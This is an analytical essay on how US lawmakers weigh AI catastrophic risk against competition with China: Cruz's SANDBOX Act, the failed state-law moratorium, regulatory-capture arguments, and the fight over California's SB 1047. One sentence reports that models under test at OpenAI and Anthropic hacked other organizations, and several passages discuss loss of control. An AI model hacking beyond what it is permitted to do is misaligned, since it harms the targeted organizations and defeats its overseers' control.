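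Most of the European Union's major technology laws came after American companies had become dominant, as Kraus notes, so they can't explain that dominance. He allows for exceptions such as a 2002 privacy directive, which may have discouraged investment in online advertising. Cruz has also said that Europe took a "prior approval" approach to the internet. For online services in general this is wrong, because an EU directive of 2000 barred member states from requiring them to get authorization before starting up. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is closer to his description, since it requires some high-risk systems to pass an assessment before they go on sale, but it is far too recent to have caused American dominance.

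Cruz's figure for that gap is about right at market exchange rates, but the two economies are still close in size once economists adjust for differences in prices. Cruz credits part of the gap to shale, so the figure can't show how much internet policy contributed.

Kraus thinks Cruz's argument about fragmentation is stronger. Where there is no EU-wide policy, a European company that wants to grow has to deal with different rules and languages in 27 countries. But this is a better argument for uniform rules than for light ones, because a strict national law would end the fragmentation just as well as a lenient one.

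The comparison with the internet is weakest where the warnings of catastrophe are most serious. Congress could let internet companies build, see what went wrong, and legislate afterward, because the mistakes were survivable. Yoshua Bengio worried that with loss of control, there may be few chances to learn this way. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made some allowance for this in a statement that accompanied Cruz's in September 2023. It opposed broad regulation but accepted rules for uses that were "certain or highly likely to be catastrophic or irreversible". So a person can favor a light touch and still want rules against catastrophe. The disagreement is over how likely the catastrophe has to be, and "highly likely" is far above the one-in-a-thousand chance that Representative Beyer thought too high to ignore.

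### The exchange with Elon Musk

Cruz's clearest statement of the tradeoff came on his podcast. In March 2025 he and his co-host interviewed Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, at the White House. Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than the smartest human within ten years, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He was then asked about Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". GovTech's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI* reports that Musk put it at "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" within a decade and added that extreme prosperity for all was the likelier outcome.

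Cruz replied that the United States was in a race with China, and that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese". In September 2026, when a host of *The View* asked him about Jacob Coxon's warning, he brought up Musk's estimate again. Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’* reports the exchange but wrongly credits Musk with the line about American robots.

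The line was partly a joke, but the argument differed from the one he made in 2023, when he mocked the idea of murderous robots. This time he did not dispute a 10 to 20 percent chance of annihilation, and answered that another danger mattered more.

Cruz has a good point if a killer robot is a weapon that obeys its commanders, because an American would much rather live in a world where the United States has such weapons than in one where only China does. But the question was about Skynet, which obeys nobody, and if a machine wipes out humanity, it hardly matters who built it. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, made roughly this argument in a Houston Chronicle article republished by GovTech, saying "we're in the same boat" if either country develops something that leads to catastrophe.

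To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose that safety rules would cut the chance of annihilation from 10 percent to 9, but that the delay would raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 10 percentage points. Rejecting the rules would then be better only if annihilation is less than ten times as bad as a Chinese lead. Few people would accept that, since even a brutal surveillance state leaves survivors who may one day get rid of it. But if the rules would cut the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, annihilation would have to be a thousand times as bad as a Chinese lead for the rules to be worth the delay. Musk's estimate of the risk is therefore not enough to decide the question without an estimate of how much the rules would reduce it.

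A defender of Cruz could also argue that American caution might not reduce the risk at all. If Chinese developers would build the same dangerous system anyway, with less care, then slowing American companies could make annihilation more likely. This is a serious argument, and it makes a race easier to defend even for someone who fears loss of control more than China. But it depends on claims about what Chinese developers would do and how close they are to building such a system, which Cruz takes for granted in his killer-robot line.

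### What the argument assumes about the race

Cruz's argument depends on speed determining who wins the race with China. When he asked Musk about the race, Musk said the outcome would depend on who controlled the factories that make AI chips. Axios (2025) observed that people who invoke the race rarely explain what its course or finish line might look like. At an Axios event in September 2025, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said that the United States needed a "metric for winning".

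The best policy depends on what winning the race means. If chips are decisive, restricting their sale to China may matter more than cutting rules at home. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at the same event that selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", while Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, wanted more of the world to build on American technology. Kraus adds that some of the policies most useful against China are themselves regulation, such as a Republican bill to require location tracking in advanced chips. Cruz opposed a Biden rule that would have limited chip exports to many countries, arguing that it would hand their markets to China.

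Cruz's argument also depends on safety rules slowing AI development a lot. Kraus cites a 2025 survey, commissioned by a trade association, in which 59 percent of small European technology businesses developing AI said that regulation had delayed them, compared with 44 percent of American ones. This gives Cruz some support, but the businesses were reporting their own delays, and the survey was not about tests for catastrophic risks. Such tests would mostly apply to frontier models, which only a handful of rich companies can afford to train. Cruz's worry about startups applies much more to broad rules, such as requiring an impact assessment for every use of AI.

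China complicates his argument. It has more national regulation of AI than the United States and has caught up anyway, according to the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*. Since 2023 it has required companies to put most public chatbots through a security assessment before release, which is much closer to prior approval than anything Congress has passed. This shows that a country can require approval in advance and remain competitive. It doesn't prove that safety rules don't hold companies back, because the Chinese rules are largely about political content and the state helps its AI companies in other ways.

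Finally, the case for speed requires the American system to stay under American control. Cruz argues that whoever leads will spread its values, and he told a hearing in September 2025 that a Chinese lead risks a world order of "surveillance and coercion". That is a strong reason to care who owns the system, if the system does what its owners want. In 2023 he asserted, without argument, that humans are responsible for where and how AI is used. Musk's estimate was of the chance that they would not be. Winning the race does not make a system easier to control, and speed may make it harder if developers drop tests to save time.

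### Waivers under the SANDBOX Act

On September 10, 2025, Cruz published his framework for AI policy. Its five aims were faster growth, free speech, an end to conflicting regulation, action against fraud and similar misuse, and respect for human dignity. As a first step, he introduced the SANDBOX Act the same day. In a regulatory sandbox, a government suspends some rules while a company tests a product under supervision. Britain began one for financial technology in 2016, and several American states followed, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*.

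The bill would let a company that develops or uses AI ask for a waiver from, or a change to, a federal regulation that obstructs it. According to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*, the company would have to list the foreseeable risks, explain why the benefits outweigh them, and report any incident that caused harm. The agency responsible for the regulation would decide, and if it refused, the company could appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would have the final say. A waiver would last up to two years, and the White House office could renew it four times, for a maximum of ten years. Each year the office would also recommend regulations for Congress to repeal or amend, which Congress could do by simple majorities, without a filibuster in the Senate.

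In *Will AI's Future be American?*, Cruz presents this as a way to regulate "based on evidence" instead of fear, because Congress would learn which rules companies most often needed to escape. He cites British sandboxes, where he says AI tools for diagnosing strokes helped triple the share of patients who regained their independence. Some existing rules do fit AI badly; transportation regulations, for example, often assume a human driver. Other rules protect people but might inconvenience companies. The US Chamber of Commerce wants to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they turned someone down, since some AI models are hard to explain.

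Critics attacked the waivers at once. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said that companies with unsafe products "could get hall passes" from the rules meant to protect the public. Anna Aurilio of the Economic Security Project told the Revolving Door Project that the bill was "a litter box", not a sandbox. Cruz said that it was "NOT a free pass", and he is largely right about the law. The White House could not waive statutes, state laws or people's existing rights to sue, and criminal liability would remain for anything a waiver did not expressly cover.

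The appeal to the White House is harder to defend. It would let an office with little knowledge of banking or medicine overrule the agency with that expertise. It is also hard to reconcile with Cruz's warnings about officials with leverage over AI companies, because a company that needs its waiver renewed every two years has a strong reason to please whoever is president.

The bill would have had little immediate effect on catastrophic risk, because no federal regulation required developers to test frontier models for weapons or loss-of-control risks. But it covers almost any agency regulation, including ones that Congress orders an agency to write. If Congress later told an agency to require such tests, a developer could ask for a waiver unless the new law ruled that out.

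### The moratorium on state AI laws

Cruz had already tried to curb state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a ten-year moratorium on states "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating artificial intelligence models". The Senate was handling the bill under special budget rules, and Cruz's version required states that wanted certain federal broadband funds to stop enforcing their AI laws. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes a condition on $500 million in new funds, but Maria Cantwell said that the wording put the whole $42 billion broadband program at risk.

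Cruz argued for preemption, a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject, on the grounds that the country is a single market. AI could not develop reasonably under "50 contradictory standards in 50 states", he told the Axios event, in a clip posted as PolitiQuote's *Ted Cruz*, and cities would add their own. He also argued that only the largest companies could afford the lawyers to cope. Yet the moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). State rules could still harm startups more than large companies, but the large companies' support makes it harder to present the moratorium as a measure for small business.

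Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) replies that the complaint about a patchwork of state laws "rings hollow". The article on the New York State Senate's site makes the stronger point that there was almost no lasting federal AI law for the states to conflict with.

Some of the fiercest opponents of the moratorium were Republicans. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had voted for the House bill without noticing the provision, and in June she said she would not vote for the bill again unless it was removed. She told Caldwell (2025), in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, that "destroying federalism" to help an industry grow was irresponsible, that nobody knew what AI would be in ten years, and that even its creators "don't know if AI will kill us all". Greene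 treated this uncertainty as a reason to let states make their own rules, whereas Cruz treats uncertainty as a reason to hold off on new ones.

Speaker Johnson defended the moratorium, telling Caldwell that "deep blue states" might smother AI and weaken the country against China, and that some of the supporting analysis was classified. He said that states could still pass criminal laws and laws of general application, and that Congress would write federal rules. Greene answered that she had not seen any such bill.

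Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee first negotiated a compromise with Cruz that, according to Inside Privacy, would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. She then abandoned it, saying that it could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking state protections. She and Cantwell offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, which the Senate adopted by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

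The 99-1 margin overstates the opposition because Cruz had given up by then and voted to remove his own provision, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. The vote also did not show that senators had accepted the warnings of catastrophe. Blackburn cited concerns about children, artists and conservatives, and other Republicans wanted to protect their states' laws and broadband money.

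Efforts to preempt state AI laws continued after the moratorium failed. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill also failed, and Trump then ordered agencies to act against the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 Senate draft that paired preemption with a federal power to block unsafe models, so preemption need not mean light regulation.

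### "We must do both"

Cruz says the country should both accelerate AI and manage its dangers. His staff published his remarks from two technology summits in September 2025 as the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*. His main example of managing danger was the Take It Down Act, which he wrote with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI fakes. He also promoted a bill to keep children under 13 off social media.

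The Take It Down Act shows what Cruz means by a proven problem. The victims are identifiable, the wrong is obvious and the remedy is narrow. An engineered pandemic could not meet that standard until it had happened. Cruz was not wholly consistent. In July 2024 he named cybersecurity vulnerabilities as something to guard against now, and by September 2026 he was working on a catastrophic-risk bill. But in 2025 "both" meant moving fast on frontier AI and regulating deepfakes and social media.

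Johnson made a similar case on March 24, 2026, at the Hill and Valley Forum, a gathering of technology executives, investors and officials. He said America would win the AI race if government resisted "the siren song of control" and industry acted as a "patriotic partner". In the text released by Speaker Johnson's office (2026), he promised a single national framework that would protect children, communities and creators, and said Congress should "regulate only where we must". He wanted to keep American AI technology out of adversaries' hands but did not mention weapons or loss of control.

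Johnson cited the moon landing and the Panama Canal as examples of what boldness could achieve. Both were government projects, so they fit poorly with an argument for government restraint. The moon program also had a clear endpoint, and Johnson did not offer one for AI.

Johnson did ask the companies to build in the United States, hire American workers and keep their technology at home, even if that meant "some minor constraints relative to competitors in foreign countries". He said a little friction from high standards came with operating in a country built on high principles. So he, too, thinks American companies can carry some burdens their rivals don't and still win. A required test of frontier models for weapons risks might be one such burden, but he was talking about factories and jobs.

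## The charge that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated or self-serving

Critics of the warnings often conflate the claim that the danger is overstated with the claim that the people who warn of it gain from the alarm. Either can be true without the other. A roofer who warns that a roof is about to collapse may be right even though he would profit from the repair. Speaker Johnson has mostly claimed that the danger is overstated. JD Vance, as a senator, questioned the motives of companies that ask for regulation, and Ted Cruz has made both claims.

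### Johnson's statements in September 2026

Johnson was under pressure to act well before he called the warnings overstated. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and his co-signers urged him in an August 10 letter to arrange public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed that models they were testing had hacked other organizations. On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. According to Common Dreams, he said AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the company's head, published an essay proposing slower development, and the four biggest AI companies soon endorsed slowing down.

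Johnson responded in two television interviews on September 13 and at a press conference on September 15. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he said at the press conference that the industry's concerns about AI wiping out humanity were overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies. He said they should slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China. Murphy (2026) reports in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* that he had said in one of the interviews that those asking for a slowdown were "the ones that are pushing the frontier". He also said that the companies had no consensus on guardrails, that Congress was less qualified than they were to understand the technology, and that Americans shouldn't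 panic.

These reasons concern who should act and how, not how dangerous AI is, and someone who shared Hubinger's estimate could agree with most of them. Johnson defers to AI developers' expertise on guardrails but not on the danger the guardrails are for. These positions are hard to reconcile, though they don't contradict each other, since engineers can understand a system well and still be bad at forecasting its effect on the world. But he would need to explain why the developers are wrong about the danger.

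He was also less dismissive than the word "overstated" suggests. Phifer reports that he told NBC the country needed safety measures to ensure that AI "doesn't run away".

### Whether companies can police themselves

On September 28, OpenAI gave Johnson some evidence that AI companies can police themselves when it announced that it would not release its next planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not meet its safety standard. The next morning, Johnson told CNBC that he hoped guardrails would be voluntary. He said that executives saw "the handwriting on the wall" and wanted to assure investors and the public that they would build AI safely (Stan, 2026, *'I hope it's voluntary'*). Hours later, he joined President Trump at the White House with AI executives, whom his office described as "super intelligence industry leaders". Afterward, he predicted that the gathering would be remembered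 as one of the most historic ever (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, 2026, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*).

Withholding a model costs a company money, so OpenAI's decision shows that a developer will sometimes put safety ahead of a launch. But OpenAI applied its own standard while the industry was under unusual scrutiny. The decision is weaker evidence of what a company would do under less scrutiny, with a rival about to release a better model. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in July 2024 (*Senate Hearing 118-732*), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". She wanted public bodies to set the measures used to evaluate AI.

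Competition makes self-policing harder. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to companies that don't, and may leave the most advanced work to less careful developers. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, said that developers who fear extinction keep building partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. Johnson accepts this reasoning for countries, saying that the United States can't stop because China would overtake it, but he did not explain why a company could stop more easily while its competitors carried on. The companies could agree to slow down together, but that might violate antitrust law, and they would have no obvious way to punish a company that broke the agreement.

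Johnson also told CNBC that product liability law would keep "everybody in check". The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to be careful before anyone gets hurt, but it works least well for the largest harms. After an extinction nobody would be left to sue, and in a lesser catastrophe a company cannot pay out more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the cost, so they would have too little reason to prevent it.

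Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed a more complete version of self-regulation. He disagreed with Trump that the issue was a "hoax" and wanted the industry to start something like a Manhattan Project to write its own rules. Companies that broke them would face consequences, and Congress could make some of them law. This would deal with the enforcement problem, but the companies would still have a large say in what the rules required. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had less faith in the companies and said the industry "can't" protect Americans (International Business Times UK, *Chris Murphy Says AI Industry 'Can't' Protect Americans*, 2026).

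### Obernolte's film robots and the letter to NIST

Jay Obernolte knows more about the technology than most other members who think the danger is exaggerated. He has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and founded a video game company. In March 2023 he told the New York Times that he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to colleagues that the chief dangers of AI would not come from "evil robots with red lasers coming out of their eyes". He has often contrasted the robots of films with practical risks such as lost privacy, surveillance and misinformation.

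Obernolte's remark is a useful correction for anyone whose idea of AI comes from *The Terminator*. It does little to answer Yoshua Bengio, who argues that people could lose control of a capable system with a slightly wrong goal, even without robots or malice. It also doesn't address the fear that a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen. And because Obernolte was ranking the risks when he spoke of the "chief" dangers, he may still take some catastrophic ones seriously.

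On December 14, 2023, Obernolte joined in a more specific criticism, of the research behind the warnings. He was one of six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, who wrote to NIST's director to urge caution. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had just placed at NIST, was preparing to fund outside research. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) lists the six.

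| Signatory | Post on the committee in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Frank Lucas (R-Oklahoma) | Chairman |
| Zoe Lofgren (D-California) | Ranking member |
| Mike Collins (R-Georgia) | Chairman, Research and Technology Subcommittee |
| Haley Stevens (D-Michigan) | Ranking member, Research and Technology Subcommittee |
| Jay Obernolte (R-California) | Chairman, Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee |
| Valerie Foushee (D-North Carolina) | Ranking member, Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee |

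The six wrote that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism from subject experts, and that researchers in the field disagreed about its scope and definitions. They wanted NIST to award money openly, hold recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers, and brief the committee on its plans. Politico reported that NIST had been planning to work with RAND, a research organization that Cruz investigated the following year.

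The criticism was largely fair in 2023. Much of the field's work appeared on blogs or as papers that no journal had reviewed, and its researchers cited one another heavily. They also stood to gain from NIST's money, so the members had good reason to insist on open competition. But weak research on a danger doesn't show that the danger is small, because a poor test can miss a real hazard as easily as it can suggest a false one. The members also complained about groups that made unsupported claims for AI's benefits, so their letter doesn't support promises of an AI boom any more than it supports predictions of extinction.

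They asked NIST to take its time, warning that good evaluations across successive generations of language models could take years to develop. That advice is sensible for building a science, but it may not be sensible for public safety if the models become much more capable in the meantime.

Distrust of the research was not limited to opponents of regulation. Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, cited the letter with approval in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) and urged NIST to help develop methods that were better grounded in evidence and protected people's rights.

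### Vance's argument about incumbents

Vance made his argument at the July 2024 hearing on privacy and AI where Kak testified. He was then a senator from Ohio and, as Axios (2024) noted, a leading contender to be Trump's running mate. Trump chose him four days after the hearing.

Vance accepted that AI raised real safety concerns, such as believable chatbots that help predators reach children. But he worried that such concerns were being used to justify regulation that would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have" and keep out new companies. He said that the heads of large technology companies very often came to Congress to describe terrible dangers and ask for regulation as soon as possible. He did not accuse them of lying, but he feared that if Congress acted "under duress from the current incumbents", the incumbents would benefit and consumers would not.

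Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, told the same hearing that only the largest companies could comply with sweeping regulation, and that he believed this was why they supported it. He described an "unholy alliance" between them and the Biden administration.

Later that month, in remarks released by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz said that wealthy AI entrepreneurs "hype up" their inventions as uniquely dangerous, although the existential dangers are "all theoretical". He said their companies place former employees in government, where they write the rules, and then applaud when lawmakers create a bureaucracy to enforce them. As a result, he argued, consultants and contractors get rich, established companies are safe from competition, and innovation moves to China. Cruz called this "regulatory capture", the term for an industry gaining control over the regulation meant to restrain it.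 The economist George Stigler made the best-known case for this idea in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

A large company can benefit from a safety law that is expensive to obey if the law hurts its rivals more. Suppose that complying costs any AI developer $10 million a year, mostly for lawyers, testers and paperwork. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but half the revenue of a startup that brings in $20 million, and the startup may close or never open. If the startup would have taken $50 million a year in profit from the large company, the large company ends up $40 million a year better off after paying its own compliance costs.

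Licensing can protect an established company from competition even if the application is cheap. While regulators review an application, an established developer can keep selling its existing products, but a startup with nothing on the market spends its investors' money waiting. A company that has a license also has a reason to argue for holding later applicants to strict standards. Morgan Reed of the App Association, a trade group that speaks for small software companies, told the hearing that licensing favors applicants with the most lawyers over those with the best technology. He predicted that it would leave "three, four, maybe five competitors".

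Reed had his own interests. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of his group's funding, and his written testimony opposed limits on how far large technology companies could expand into AI. It also disputed that a handful of companies dominated the market, which makes Vance's worry about incumbents look less urgent.

Reed's examples also show why it matters which companies a rule covers. Most of the small businesses he described were adapting models built by others. One customized an open model for a client and cut the client's manual review of news articles by 90 percent. A licensing requirement for frontier developers would not apply to that business directly, but it could still hurt the business if it discouraged the release of open models or left fewer suppliers, who could then charge more.

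### What self-interest explains

A motive to exaggerate makes a claim weaker evidence, though it does not show that the claim is false. If an executive would call AI dangerous whether or not it was, the executive's warning is almost no evidence of danger. Tests that outsiders can check, or warnings from people with less to gain, would be better evidence.

Many of the people who warn of catastrophe have no AI product to protect. Bengio is an academic, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. In September 2024 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI, and Helen Toner, a Georgetown researcher and former member of OpenAI's board (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Such people can have other interests, including grants, attention and shares in a former employer, but a call to slow a company down would normally make its shares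 less valuable. Marks mentioned commercial incentives to explain why developers keep building AI, not why they warn about it.

Another version of the charge is that the warnings are marketing. A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may impress customers and investors. This version is harder to dismiss than the one about regulation, because in AI the same ability can be both the danger and the selling point. But it doesn't easily explain why someone would resign over the danger.

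The argument about compliance costs is weaker against rules with a size threshold. SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic harm, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so a startup with $20 million in revenue would have had little to fear from it as a developer. Ryan Calo, a law professor, supported different requirements for companies of different sizes at the July 2024 hearing, because Google, Meta and Amazon can follow far more detailed rules than small businesses can. But thresholds don't help a challenger that has grown just large enough to cross them, and a threshold based only on computing power will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper.

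The largest AI companies have supported some strict safety rules and opposed others, though one would expect them to support such rules if they were the main beneficiaries. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, supported it. Sam Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models, but at Cruz's hearing two years later he warned against requiring companies to get government approval before release. Microsoft and Meta wanted the moratorium on state AI laws. Kak told the July 2024 hearing that some large companies were urging regulators to look only at what models produce, not at how companies train them.

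A defender of Vance could reply that companies ask for regulation in general and then fight any bill that would cost them much, which fits Altman's record fairly well. But if large companies use talk about safety to get weak rules that suit them, Congress could write stricter rules without their help. Cruz would rather pass very little, which would also suit many of these companies.

Vance's argument applies best to a broad licensing system whose standards the leading companies help to write. It also gives some reason to be wary of the slowdown that those companies endorsed in September 2026. If every developer had to slow down together, the leaders could keep their lead while spending less, and new companies would find it harder to catch up. A slowdown that applied only to the most advanced models would instead give smaller rivals time to catch up.

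The people who say the danger is exaggerated can have financial interests too. In September 2024, Johnson told Axios that he was wary of "red tape" on AI, a view informed by conversations with people such as Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen compared AI safety advocates to the Baptists who sincerely supported Prohibition, and executives who want regulation to the bootleggers who profited from it. His firm benefits if Congress leaves AI companies alone. That doesn't make him wrong, but anyone who doubts Altman's warnings because of his financial interests should doubt Andreessen's reassurances for the same reason.

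### Obernolte's bill on catastrophic risk

Obernolte has moved further than Johnson. In February 2024 he said that the House AI task force would "create legislation", but in September Johnson told Axios that its report would offer principles and probably no specific bills. That month Obernolte sponsored a bill to give NIST a permanent center for research on AI safety and reliability, less than a year after he questioned the rigor of such research. In June 2026, the day before House Republicans planned to release a national AI framework that Obernolte had led, Johnson said he was "very optimistic" about it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday* (2026).

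Obernolte and Lori Trahan then introduced a bill that would make large frontier developers publish safety frameworks that address whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". This means that he considers such risks practical enough to legislate about. He could do so without believing in the robots seen in films, since an engineered epidemic or a cyberattack on the power grid would also count as a catastrophe.

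The bill also avoids much of what worried Vance. It applies to large developers and would require them to publish a framework, not obtain a license that they could use against competitors. They might still welcome the bill's three-year preemption of state laws on AI development.

The bill was already before the House when Johnson told NBC in September that he would recall members for a vote on AI regulation "if we had a solution". He may have meant a bill that could pass, since Roll Call reported that week that no AI safety bill seemed to have a critical mass of support.

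## The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Zoe Lofgren, who signed the 2023 letter to NIST with Obernolte, also objects that lawmakers who focus on an imagined catastrophe neglect people whom AI is already hurting. She made this case most fully in August 2024, when she tried to stop SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from the largest models. Seven other California Democrats in the House joined her, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, opposed the bill separately.

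The argument was already familiar. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to the editorial, says such critics want to push the question of extinction aside or into the distant future. Lofgren applied the argument to a particular bill, which makes her version easier to check.

### What SB 1047 required

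Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further on extra data), if the fine-tuning was very large and cost more than $10 million.

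Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
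- other harms of comparable severity

The definition left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan with any sensitive parts removed. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm and take "reasonable care" to prevent that. The bill banned release if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

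The attorney general could seek penalties if a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, on top of any damages. The bill also included protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. None of the duties it placed on developers concerned bias, deepfakes or lost jobs.

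### Lofgren's letter and Wiener's reply

Lofgren wrote to Wiener on August 7, in a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She said she rarely contacted the state legislature about its bills but felt obliged to as ranking member of the committee responsible for AI. Wiener (2024) answered her in detail four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*.

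Lofgren complained that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". Wiener replied that existential risks of the *Terminator* kind were not its focus. His examples were a model that helps someone create a new pathogen and a cyberattack that shuts down the electric grid or the banking system, harms he called catastrophic "though not necessarily existential". The bill's text supports him, since a single bad wildfire can exceed its threshold of $500 million in damage without being an existential risk. But the clause about models acting with little oversight covers a form of loss of control, so the bill was not only about people misusing AI.

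Lofgren also wrote that the bill largely ignored "demonstrable" risks, including misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental impacts and workforce displacement. Wiener suggested that she was judging a California bill by the habits of Congress. Congress often combines proposals on a subject into one large package, whereas California legislators usually consider them one at a time and don't expect any single bill to solve everything. He said that about 30 AI bills were still moving through the legislature and described nine, which dealt with sexual and political deepfakes, digital replicas of dead performers, AI-generated child abuse images, the labeling of AI content, and bias in automated decisions. The nine bills covered three of the five harms Lofgren had listed, but not environmental impacts or workforce displacement.

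On weapons, Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. She was right that none had done so, but that would also be true if models were only now becoming dangerous, so tests of what they can do are better evidence. Wiener's evidence was fairly thin. He quoted an expert who had tested one model intensively and said that such tools had gone from terrible to "quite good" within a year, and he cited a prediction by Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, that models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. He cited no experiment showing that a model made anyone more likely to succeed in building a weapon. The lack of evidence is a better objection to the bill's penalties than to its testing requirement, because testing is how one would gather the evidence.

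Lofgren thought the tests were not ready. She wrote that AI safety science was "still in its infancy" and that the bill required firms to follow guidance from industry and NIST that did not yet exist. Wiener pointed to a detailed draft that NIST had issued in July and to testing commitments that the largest developers had already made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. He wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for completely clear standards. The final text required developers only to "consider" the guidance, so they did not have to follow it.

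Her underlying worry is harder to answer. Without a reliable test for whether a model could cause critical harm, a developer can't be sure it has met its legal duty. Courts apply "reasonable care" to many products that have no technical standard, but they usually have past accidents to learn from.

Lofgren's strongest objection concerned open models, which a developer publishes for anyone to download and modify. Small companies often build on these because they can't afford to train their own. She argued that developers would stop publishing open models if the law held them liable for what other people did with the models. Under the bill's final text, the original developer was no longer responsible once somebody else had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning the model. But removing a model's safeguards usually costs far less, and the developer had to consider cheap modifications when it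 assessed the risk. The bill might therefore have stopped a company from publishing a model that was safe in its original form.

Lofgren accepted that this might be justified if open models were dangerous enough. She thought the evidence suggested they were not, and cited a federal report from the previous month that advised the government to monitor open models but not yet restrict them. The disagreement was therefore about timing. A developer cannot recall the copies of a model after publishing it, so monitoring works only if the danger becomes apparent before somebody publishes a dangerous model.

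Her objection to the shutdown requirement was weaker. She wrote that "kill switches" would ruin the businesses that grow up around AI models, since no entrepreneur would build on a system that its developer could turn off at any time. Wiener replied that the requirement applied only to models in the developer's possession, and the final text says so. Entrepreneurs were also already building products on closed models such as OpenAI's, even though OpenAI could cut off their access whenever it chose.

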